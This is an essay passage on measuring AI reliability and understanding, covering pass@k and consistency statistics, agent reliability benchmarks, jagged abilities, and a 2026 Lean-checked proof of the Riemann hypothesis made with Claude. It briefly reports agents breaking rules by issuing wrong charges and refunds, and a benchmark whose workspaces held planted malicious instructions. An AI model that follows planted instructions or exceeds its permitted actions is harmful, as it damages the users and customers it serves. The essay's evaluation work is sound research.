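One of the new tests, which was surprisingly hard, required the model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which was indistinguishable from chance. We can't tell from the score alone which step failed. If the model had accidentally left a correct option in the question, choosing that option would have been correct.

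Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared self-agreement with mistakes that physicians had confirmed in models' answers to clinical cases. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on ordinary benchmarks. The correlation comes from only ten models, so it should be read cautiously, but it could arise because a model that consistently misjudges when a symptom is urgent will give bad advice and then approve it. Self-questioning can show that a model's grasp of a concept is unstable, but it can't detect mistakes the model makes consistently.

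Models also still have difficulty judging definitions, at least in software engineering. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models have good knowledge of the terms and can detect when one appears in the wrong context. But they often fail to detect incomplete definitions and sometimes reject correct ones because of made-up connections. This casts further doubt on definitions as a keystone, since a model may produce a good definition that it could not reliably tell from a bad one.

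Newer image systems allow a fairer test than Midjourney and CLIP did, because one model can both answer in words and draw. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer either way, for example by naming the author of a novel or drawing a portrait of that author. On questions of world knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image answered 95% correctly in words and 63% in pictures. It answered 59% correctly both ways, as one would expect if the two abilities were unrelated, though it made too few mistakes in words for this to be a strong test. On questions that required reasoning, it answered 61% correctly in words and 31% in pictures.

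The models could usually state the answer better than they could draw it, which is the reverse of the original paradox. On instructions to edit a picture, however, some models, including Gemini, did slightly better at drawing the result than at describing it. Wang and colleagues also taught some models new facts through text alone or pictures alone, and found that this often had little effect on how the models performed in the other format. A model can thus store what looks like one fact in two barely connected places. Image generators have improved since those tests, so the sizes of the gaps are probably out of date.

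Other recent studies compare how well models grasp a situation with how well they act on it. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on 400 scenarios about people's rights in everyday life. Every model scored higher on comprehending the situation than on reasoning about what the person could do. The average drop was 24%. It was between 28% and 37% for the four weakest models, but only 5% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, from 4.41 to 4.17 out of 5. This is the best sign that stronger models may be closing the gap. The two marks measure different things, though, and a 4 for reasoning may be harder to earn than a 4 for comprehension. *How Far Are We?* (2026) tested models on contest problems in mathematical modelling, and scores likewise fell steadily from identifying the problem to solving it, writing the code and analysing the results.

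*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines a gap of this kind in reasoning about other minds. A model might correctly answer that a shopper can't know that the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and then predict that the shopper will put it back on the shelf. On one benchmark, accuracy was between 21 and 72 percentage points lower on questions that required applying such knowledge than on questions that asked for it directly. The gap varied considerably between benchmarks. Extra help in the prompt and further training each recovered some of the lost accuracy. This suggests that in at least some of these failures, the model had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. A single question about what the shopper knows would not have revealed those failures.

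## How much does one success say about the next attempt?

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on another. That is a problem for R4, which says that the system exercises its capability dependably. If people see only the successful attempts, it is also a problem for R2, because the output may result more from selection than from capability.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

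Suppose a system solves a task with probability $p$ each time it tries, and no attempt influences another. It then fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, and in every other case it succeeds at least once. The probability that it succeeds all $k$ times is $p^k$. Researchers call these two chances pass@k and pass^k:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k.$$

If a system succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 0.9999, while the probability that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.656. The system is therefore almost perfect for someone who needs one good answer and can recognise it, but it will fail someone who needs four good answers in a row about a third of the time.

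A showpiece picked from a large batch, such as the best of 512 avocado armchairs, hardly helps distinguish a strong system from a weak one. With 1,000 attempts, pass@k is 0.99996 for a weak system with a $p$ of 0.01 and practically 1 for a strong system with a $p$ of 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.00004. If each system had made one attempt and its developers had published the result whatever it was, a success would have favoured the strong system by 90 to 1.

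The same reasoning gives a direct answer about the next attempt. Imagine a viewer who knows nothing about $p$ and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The viewer should expect the next attempt to succeed with a probability of 50%. After learning that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeded, the viewer should change this to

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,[1-(1-p)^n]\,dp}{\int_0^1 [1-(1-p)^n]\,dp}=\frac{n+3}{2(n+2)}.$$

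If the model succeeded on its only attempt, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 2/3. If the viewer knows only that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the probability is 50.05%, barely above the viewer's starting estimate of 50%.

Even an unselected success leaves a system's failure rate very uncertain. To be 95% confident that the system fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need to see about 299 successes in a row, because a system that fails exactly 1% of the time still has nearly a 5% chance of producing that many.

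These formulas assume that attempts are independent, but attempts often aren't. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against simply multiplying their success rates. Suppose three copies of a model check a document and each misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time. All three miss it 0.1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single copy, if they always miss the same errors.

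Pan and colleagues also argue that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. An impressive output usually comes without any of these. The definition of failure can make a large difference. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and a request for human review as a success if the system made it after noticing that its reasoning was incomplete.

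### What an average hides

Most benchmarks report average accuracy over many tasks, but systems with the same average can behave very differently. Compare one that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest with another that solves every task half of the time:

| | Always solves half the tasks | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 94% |
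| pass^4 | 50% | 6% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0 |

The consistency score comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The variance of a single success-or-failure outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 1/4, when $p$ is one half. Dividing by that maximum gives $4p(1-p)$, and subtracting the result from 1 gives

$$1-4p(1-p)=(2p-1)^2.$$

A system's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the system solves 90% of the time contributes only 0.64, so occasional failures lower the score quickly.

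A system that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. The score is also slightly too high when testers make few attempts. With five runs per task, a system that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because some tasks will succeed or fail in most of their runs by chance.

For most practical work, the first system in the table is easier to use. Once people know which tasks it can do, they can give it those tasks and do the rest themselves. With the second system, they have to check everything it produces.

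### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to show that a machine will behave. They divide it into four dimensions with twelve measures between them:

| Dimension | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of those actions, and in cost |
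| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults in tools, changes of data format, and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the system breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. Discrimination is the tendency to report higher confidence on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports do not help users decide which tasks to check. The Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, penalises this lack of discrimination as well as poor calibration.

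The safety measures distinguish between systems with the same accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools over several steps, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found mistakes in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. It also received five rewordings of each request, and in some runs its tools broke down or returned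 data in an unfamiliar format.

Calibration and safety improved noticeably in the newer models. The newest broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency hardly improved. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to do a task. Agents tended to take similar actions each time but in a different order.

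Most models performed well despite broken tools and rearranged data, but many, oddly, remained sensitive to harmless rewording, as the first DALL-E had been. Models' ability to tell their successes from their failures (discrimination) improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, so better calibration did not always improve discrimination.

Overall reliability rose only slightly in two years, by a moderate amount on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The overall score excludes safety, which did improve, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The settings also differed between models. Where possible, the software always took the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness. Reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their defaults, which may have made them look less consistent than they could be. They were still generally more reliable than the other models, so the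 settings can hardly be the only reason the overall gain was small. The 26 customer service tasks are also a small sample.

### Would enough capability make a system reliable?

Reliability needs separate study as long as models make mistakes. At any accuracy below 100%, one model may fail on a fixed set of tasks that people can learn to avoid, while another fails on a different set each time. A model that solved every task would always be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would then need no separate study, but they call this argument "practically vacuous" when accuracy is less than perfect. Current models are far from perfect on realistic work, and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

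The reply is sound, but the objection is stronger on easy tasks than the reply suggests. If a model's average accuracy is 98%, its average chance of succeeding four times in a row is at least about 92%, however its failures are distributed across the questions. At an average of 50%, that chance can be anywhere between 6% and 50%. Greater capability therefore does make a model more consistent on any fixed set of questions, though a small change in the questions may bring the failures back.

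*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, examines this case. It tests 18 models on 544 easy prompts, 316 with images and 228 with text alone. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

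Humanity's First Exam groups its prompts into 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, at 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

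The drop from 97% to 86% is much smaller than independent errors would produce. If each answer had a separate 3% chance of being wrong, only $0.97^{16}$, or about 61%, of families would have no mistakes. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 97.8% on single attempts, the same calculation gives about 70%. Its actual score is 92.4%, much closer to the maximum possible of 97.8%. The best models' failures must therefore be concentrated in certain families, which makes these models closer to the system in the earlier table that always solves the same tasks.

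That is good news if users can tell which questions are risky, and to some extent they can. Kelly and colleagues classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Since 58% of the prompts contain images, models made at least about twice as many errors per image prompt as per text prompt. The breakdown in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) is 31% for misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% for miscounted objects. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

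But the exam is not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues began with elementary mistakes by models, shared on social media. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to have "shock value", meaning that a wrong answer would look absurd. The exam is therefore useful for finding weak spots but will exaggerate how often models make mistakes on everyday questions.

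Human raters also made mistakes. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the five leading models. If mistakes were independent, a person with that average would give sixteen correct answers in only about 21% of families. Human mistakes cluster too, so the real figure would be higher, but it would still be wrong to compare the models with a person who never makes mistakes.

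Small error rates matter more when an agent takes many steps. Rojas points out that a model with 96–98% accuracy can fail most long tasks if its errors accumulate. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, more than half of 23-step tasks would contain a mistake.

Another test, ShellBench, consists of 100 everyday tasks that take many steps, such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best of 12 models completed 62.5% of the tasks, and that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety check. The workspaces contained outdated records and, in some cases, planted malicious instructions, so errors that compound across steps are only part of the difficulty.

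### Jagged abilities

Researchers use "jaggedness" to mean that a system does hard tasks well but fails at some that people find easy. This differs from inconsistency. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of jaggedness. In the 15 puzzle, the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a grid with one empty space until the tiles are in order. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on a million randomly scrambled boards, each with a full solution.

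The model then solved 99.9% of scrambled boards it had never seen. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised the answers. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on an already solved board. It assigned its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

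The training examples explain this. Only about one random board in three million is within twenty moves of the solution, so a million random boards will contain, on average, about a third of one such board. The easiest puzzles were therefore the rarest in training. People learn the easy puzzles first, so anyone who watched the model solve 2,998 of 3,000 difficult boards would assume that it could make the last move.

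Repeating the attempt wouldn't help because Bhatia always took the model's most probable move, so on the easiest board the model would fail in the same way every time and get a perfect consistency score. Even a very accurate measurement of $p$ on one kind of task is therefore no guide to $p$ on another, including one that looks like a simpler version of the first. The model's confidence wouldn't have helped anyone predict the failure either.

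A model that has seen only scrambled puzzles is an extreme case. Developers train large models on a very wide range of material and can add examples once they learn of a weakness. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick reports that for Claude Fable 5.2, jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The model turned a small USB keyboard with a few lighted keys into a games console on its first attempt, although Mollick could find no public instructions for doing so.

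The remaining weaknesses were in taste and judgement. Mollick had the model recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and other AI models found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week website with tests, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. The model also explained the rhythm and wording of poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes when told, but didn't notice any of them itself. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model, the instructions or a difference in taste.

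Text-based trick questions show a similar change. SimpleBench has more than 200 of these questions, on which nine people averaged 83.7%. Its website once stated that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out that claim.

Simple errors still occur, but rarely enough that a user may not see one. Someone who tries a dozen demanding projects, mostly in text and code, has little chance of meeting a mistake that occurs on 3% of elementary questions and mostly involves pictures. Humanity's First Exam is designed to find such mistakes. Its questions have definite answers, so it can't detect poor judgement, such as a dull website design. Poor judgement may be the more serious problem for people who want to hand over whole projects, since noticing it may require the taste or knowledge they hoped not to need.

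Time horizons, another common measure of progress, give little information about dependability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds half of the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

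Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours, and its odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task. The odds are even at ten hours, 4 to 1 at two and a half hours, and 100 to 1 at six minutes, so someone who wanted 99% success could give it only tasks of six minutes or less. Real curves may be steeper or shallower, but the 50% horizon will always be longer than the 99% horizon.

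"Half of the time" can also have either meaning from the earlier table. The model might always solve half of the ten-hour tasks and never the rest, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Its chance of solving a random ten-hour task four times in a row would be 50% in the first case and about 6% in the second. Time horizons can therefore grow quickly while consistency hardly changes.

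### When variation helps

Much of the variation in a model's output comes from choosing tokens at random, which developers can control with a setting called temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the most likely token for a chair's shape is "egg", at 30%, and "avocado" has a probability of 1%. "Egg" is then 30 times as likely as "avocado" at a temperature of 1, 900 times as likely at 0.5, and only about 5.5 times as likely at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model chooses "egg" almost every time.

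This kind of variation helps a system find a solution but makes it less reliable. For a given average accuracy, pass@k is highest, and pass^k lowest, when the chance of success is the same on every task. The two systems in the earlier table are the extreme cases. The varied system solves 94% of tasks within four attempts but succeeds on all four only 6% of the time, while the perfectly consistent system gains nothing from trying again.

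An inventor can therefore tolerate a success rate that would be unacceptable in a bank. If one idea in a hundred works and ideas are easy to test, a hundred attempts will on average produce one that works, and the inventor can discard the other 99. But if an agent approves only some of five identical refund requests, a customer whose request is refused can't discard that result.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency and be nearly useless. An agent that tries several routes through a task may find a better one or get around an unexpected obstacle, although its work becomes harder to audit. During training, too much consistency may keep a model from discovering other strategies. They suggest dropping or reweighting any measure that conflicts with the user's purpose.

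Variation can also expose guesswork. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement was a sign that it had no reliable answer. If it had given the same wrong date three times, a user might well have believed it.

Variation between attempts helps only if a verifier, which may be a person, a program or an experiment, can identify the successful ones. Choosing blindly among 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate gives a 1% chance of success, the same as making one attempt. A verifier that makes occasional mistakes improves the odds, but by less than one might expect. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of the incorrect ones. Of 1,000 attempts, it will accept about 10 correct answers and about 10 incorrect ones, so about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

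## What do the AI proofs of 2026 show?

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, is far more reliable than a verifier that accepts 1% of incorrect answers. In November 2026, mathematicians used it to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, within a day of the proof's release and before anyone understood it.

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the hypothesis, if true, puts the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Up to one million, for example, the standard estimate is about 78,628 primes and the true count is 78,498.

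Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November and said he had found it with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of functions related to zeta.

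Alpöge's announcement also said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres (2026) repeated the figure in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Three days later Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke, which angered many mathematicians, according to VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages but gives no source. Alpöge also wrote that most of the material was probably unnecessary. He was proved right on 25 November, when Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines.

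### How Lean checks a proof

A proof in Lean is written in a formal language. Lean breaks it down into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. For example, suppose a number is defined as even if it equals some whole number added to itself. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, $a=r+r$ and $b=s+s$, is even, the writer gives $r+s$ as the number to double and shows that $a+b=(r+s)+(r+s)$. If the writer gives $r-s$ instead, or rearranges the sum without a rule that permits it, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel applies the same checks whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

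Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on 21 November.

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
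2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement? Code could change a definition so that the claim becomes trivial. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, which relies on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

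The last of these checks ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have interfered. One independent checker, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nanoda took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof. Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Anthropic's own coding tool to run their checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run without Claude.

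### Who did what

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's own account, which is the main account of the work. The timeline runs from 6 October, with an OpenAI announcement on a related method, to 16 November. Alpöge writes that he set the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right place to try them on the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

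The proof builds on a method that Stepanov used for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a function with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated $m$ times, there can be at most $d/m$ solutions. It is hard to find anything like a repeated zero for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, applied in a chain. Claude suggested that for a sum over the prime powers up to $X$, the chain should have $\sqrt{X}$ links, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

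This is the account of one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude, but it still gives him a substantial part in the result. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted his months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Claude had also failed at the same problem earlier in the year. In August Anthropic published a result that Claude had found as a by-product when asked to resolve the hypothesis itself. The later success may owe something to a better model as well as to Alpöge, but it can't be credited to Claude working alone. Premise R2 in the argument for reliability requires that an output owe little to human help, so the single-prompt results are clearer evidence for R2, although they concern a different company's model.

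### What a checker adds to an unreliable generator

Suppose a share $p$ of a generator's attempts are correct. A checker accepts a share $s$ of the correct attempts and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the incorrect ones. The probability that an accepted attempt is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}.$$

If a generator is right once in 10,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the incorrect ones, only about 1% of what the checker accepts is correct. If the checker instead accepts one incorrect attempt in a billion, 99.999% of what it accepts is correct. The generator is the same in both cases, so all the added certainty comes from the checker. A better generator would mainly save time, since one that is right nine times in ten usually needs only one or two attempts, while the poor one needs 10,000 on average.

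Checking matters even more inside a long proof. If a writer makes a mistake in one step out of a million on average, a proof of a million steps has only a 37% chance of being free of mistakes. If a checker examines every step as it is written, the writer can expect to redo about one step. An unreliable system can therefore produce a very long proof with no errors, and an error-free proof doesn't show that the system made few errors while writing it.

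This certainty applies only to what the checker has verified. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came in September with both a Lean proof and a written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two do not correspond, according to Torres's summary of their paper. The written proof might still be right, but the Lean check doesn't show that it is.

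Proofs written by people also need checking. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted the mathematician Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. One step was equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the proof was circular.

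The Riemann proof is strong evidence that Alpöge and Claude together had a real capability, because they could not have found it by chance. Even if each line of the 76,000-line version had offered only two choices, there would be about $10^{22{,}878}$ possible texts, far too many to search by trial and error. Lean narrows the search by rejecting invalid steps, but it doesn't indicate which valid steps are worth taking, so Alpöge and Claude must have chosen well many times in a row. Claude also could not have memorised the proof, since none existed. If Alpöge's account is accurate, much of the capability was Claude's. The proof doesn't show how often Claude succeeds at such problems.

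### How often do the systems fail?

First Proof, a project by a team of leading mathematicians, measures this more directly. The team collects research-level problems from many areas of mathematics and pays experts to grade the answers. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports on the second round, in June 2026, which had ten problems and four entrants. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The best system, IMProofBench, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. A proof passed if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, and the counts are inexact because some answers were borderline.

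IMProofBench has the same ChatGPT model at its core but can consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it gets stuck. The extra help may explain its higher score, though a difference of about two problems is too small to be sure. All four entrants together solved only six or seven problems, so running the other three alongside the best system would have added at most one solved problem.

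With only ten problems, a system that solves six or seven could have a true success rate anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. The models have also improved since June. But the round did show what the failures were like for the people who had to deal with them. Howlett describes "copious amounts of garbage" among the outputs, and Lauren Williams, a member of the team, called grading them "painful" and "thankless". Lean would have done much of the grading if the systems had written formal proofs.

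For the August result, Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude explored 650 unsuccessful ideas before it raised a known lower bound related to the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The count shows how many failures can precede a polished result, but it doesn't mean that Claude succeeds once in 651 attempts, because one "idea" may have taken a few seconds and another many hours. There seems to be no such count for the Riemann proof. OpenAI's 377 results can't be turned into a success rate either without the number of problems the model tried.

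Claude was also a poor judge of what AI could do. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the hypothesis would be proved within a 40-day window, and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters on Metaculus were no better, with an expected date of around 2035.

### Must people be able to understand a proof?

Some critics deny that the problem has a solution yet. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, accept that machines can check formal proofs but argue that mathematicians need proofs they can grasp and share. They had set out the argument two months earlier, about Navier–Stokes. In De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math* (2026), a logical proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it, while an intelligible proof lets mathematicians see what makes the theorem true and use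 its ideas elsewhere. Applied to the Riemann hypothesis, the argument runs:

1. Solving a mathematical problem takes a proof that is both logically correct and intelligible.
2. The Lean proof is logically correct, but mathematicians do not yet find it intelligible.
- Conclusion: AI has answered the question of whether the hypothesis is true, but has not yet solved the problem.

The second premise was clearly true in November. Buzzard, who did not doubt the theorem, said at the time, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett). A mathematician who runs Lean on the 17 million lines learns that the hypothesis holds, but gets no idea to use on the next problem.

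De Toffoli and Duede support the first premise by appealing to the purpose of proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to either problem, explains that a proof gives understanding as well as certainty. A proof people can read also lets them check a claim for themselves. Lean partly preserves this advantage, since anyone can run the checkers, but they have to trust the software and the computer. De Toffoli and Duede don't treat intelligibility as enough by itself. They cite a warning by the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that a major insight with incomplete proofs can become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

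The first premise is objectionable because it makes a proof's status depend on its readers. If mathematicians come to understand the Lean code next year, the problem will go from unsolved to solved even though the code is the same. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this and say that a community solves a problem over time. Then the disagreement is largely about the word "solve", and both sides can agree on what is missing. Knowing for certain that the hypothesis is true is valuable even without understanding why. As Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those results now hold unconditionally, whether or not anybody understands why the hypothesis is true.

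Other mathematicians accept that understanding is the goal and want their field to value explanation more. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs. McBurnett quotes Tao's view that the most valuable stage comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that proofs earned credit because they were a proxy for human understanding, and that machines weaken the proxy when they produce proofs without that understanding. Sanderson therefore wants academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations".

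On the day of the announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by how "digested" they were. The Riemann proof came last, but work to digest it began quickly. Within two days, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with Claude and two other AI systems that aims to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps taken on trust. These texts may be a good start, but Tao considers AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

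### Did the model understand it?

Whether people understand the proof is a separate question from whether Claude did. Buzzard's "we" refers to people, and De Toffoli and Duede likewise argue from what mathematicians can grasp. A proof could be opaque to every mathematician even if the system that wrote it understood its ideas well. Claude may also have written the code without seeing a beautiful idea that people may one day find in it.

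De Toffoli and Duede also point out that nobody used to be able to produce an enormously complicated logical proof without grasping the ideas behind it. A correct proof of that size was therefore excellent evidence of understanding in a human mathematician. This is premise U4, that a system without understanding would be much less likely to produce the output, applied to mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede think AI has separated the two kinds of proof, but a proof that people find unintelligible doesn't show that its producer had no ideas. The length of Alpöge's code doesn't show this either, since he made it long partly as a joke.

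Claude's suggestion about the chain of theta lifts is the most interesting evidence so far. According to Alpöge, Claude saw how long the chain had to be for the old method to work in a new setting. This is close to de Regt's sign of understanding, which is seeing roughly what a theory implies without working it out in full. But Alpöge is an admiring collaborator, and he chose to report this one remark out of what he says were tens of such moments. It would be stronger evidence if we also had a record of Claude's other suggestions, including the ones that made no sense.

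Questions about the proof would be a better test, provided the answers aren't already online. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function with a symmetry much like zeta's but with some zeros off the line. Any valid proof of the hypothesis must therefore use a property of zeta that their function lacks. A model that understood the proof should be able to find the step that fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function and explain why, while one that could only repeat the steps would probably struggle, especially if the tester invented further functions of the same kind. Rubinstein's guide is weaker evidence. Its gaps might be there because the AI systems couldn't explain the argument, or just because the work was two days old, and those systems may not include the model that found the proof.

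Simplifying a proof can also be evidence of understanding, because someone who understands an argument can tell which parts are necessary. The rewritten proof is less than 1/200 as long as the original. But some of that reduction was probably easy, because Alpöge had left in so much unnecessary material, and a program can delete unused results without understanding them. Replacing a long part of the argument with one new idea would be much stronger evidence.

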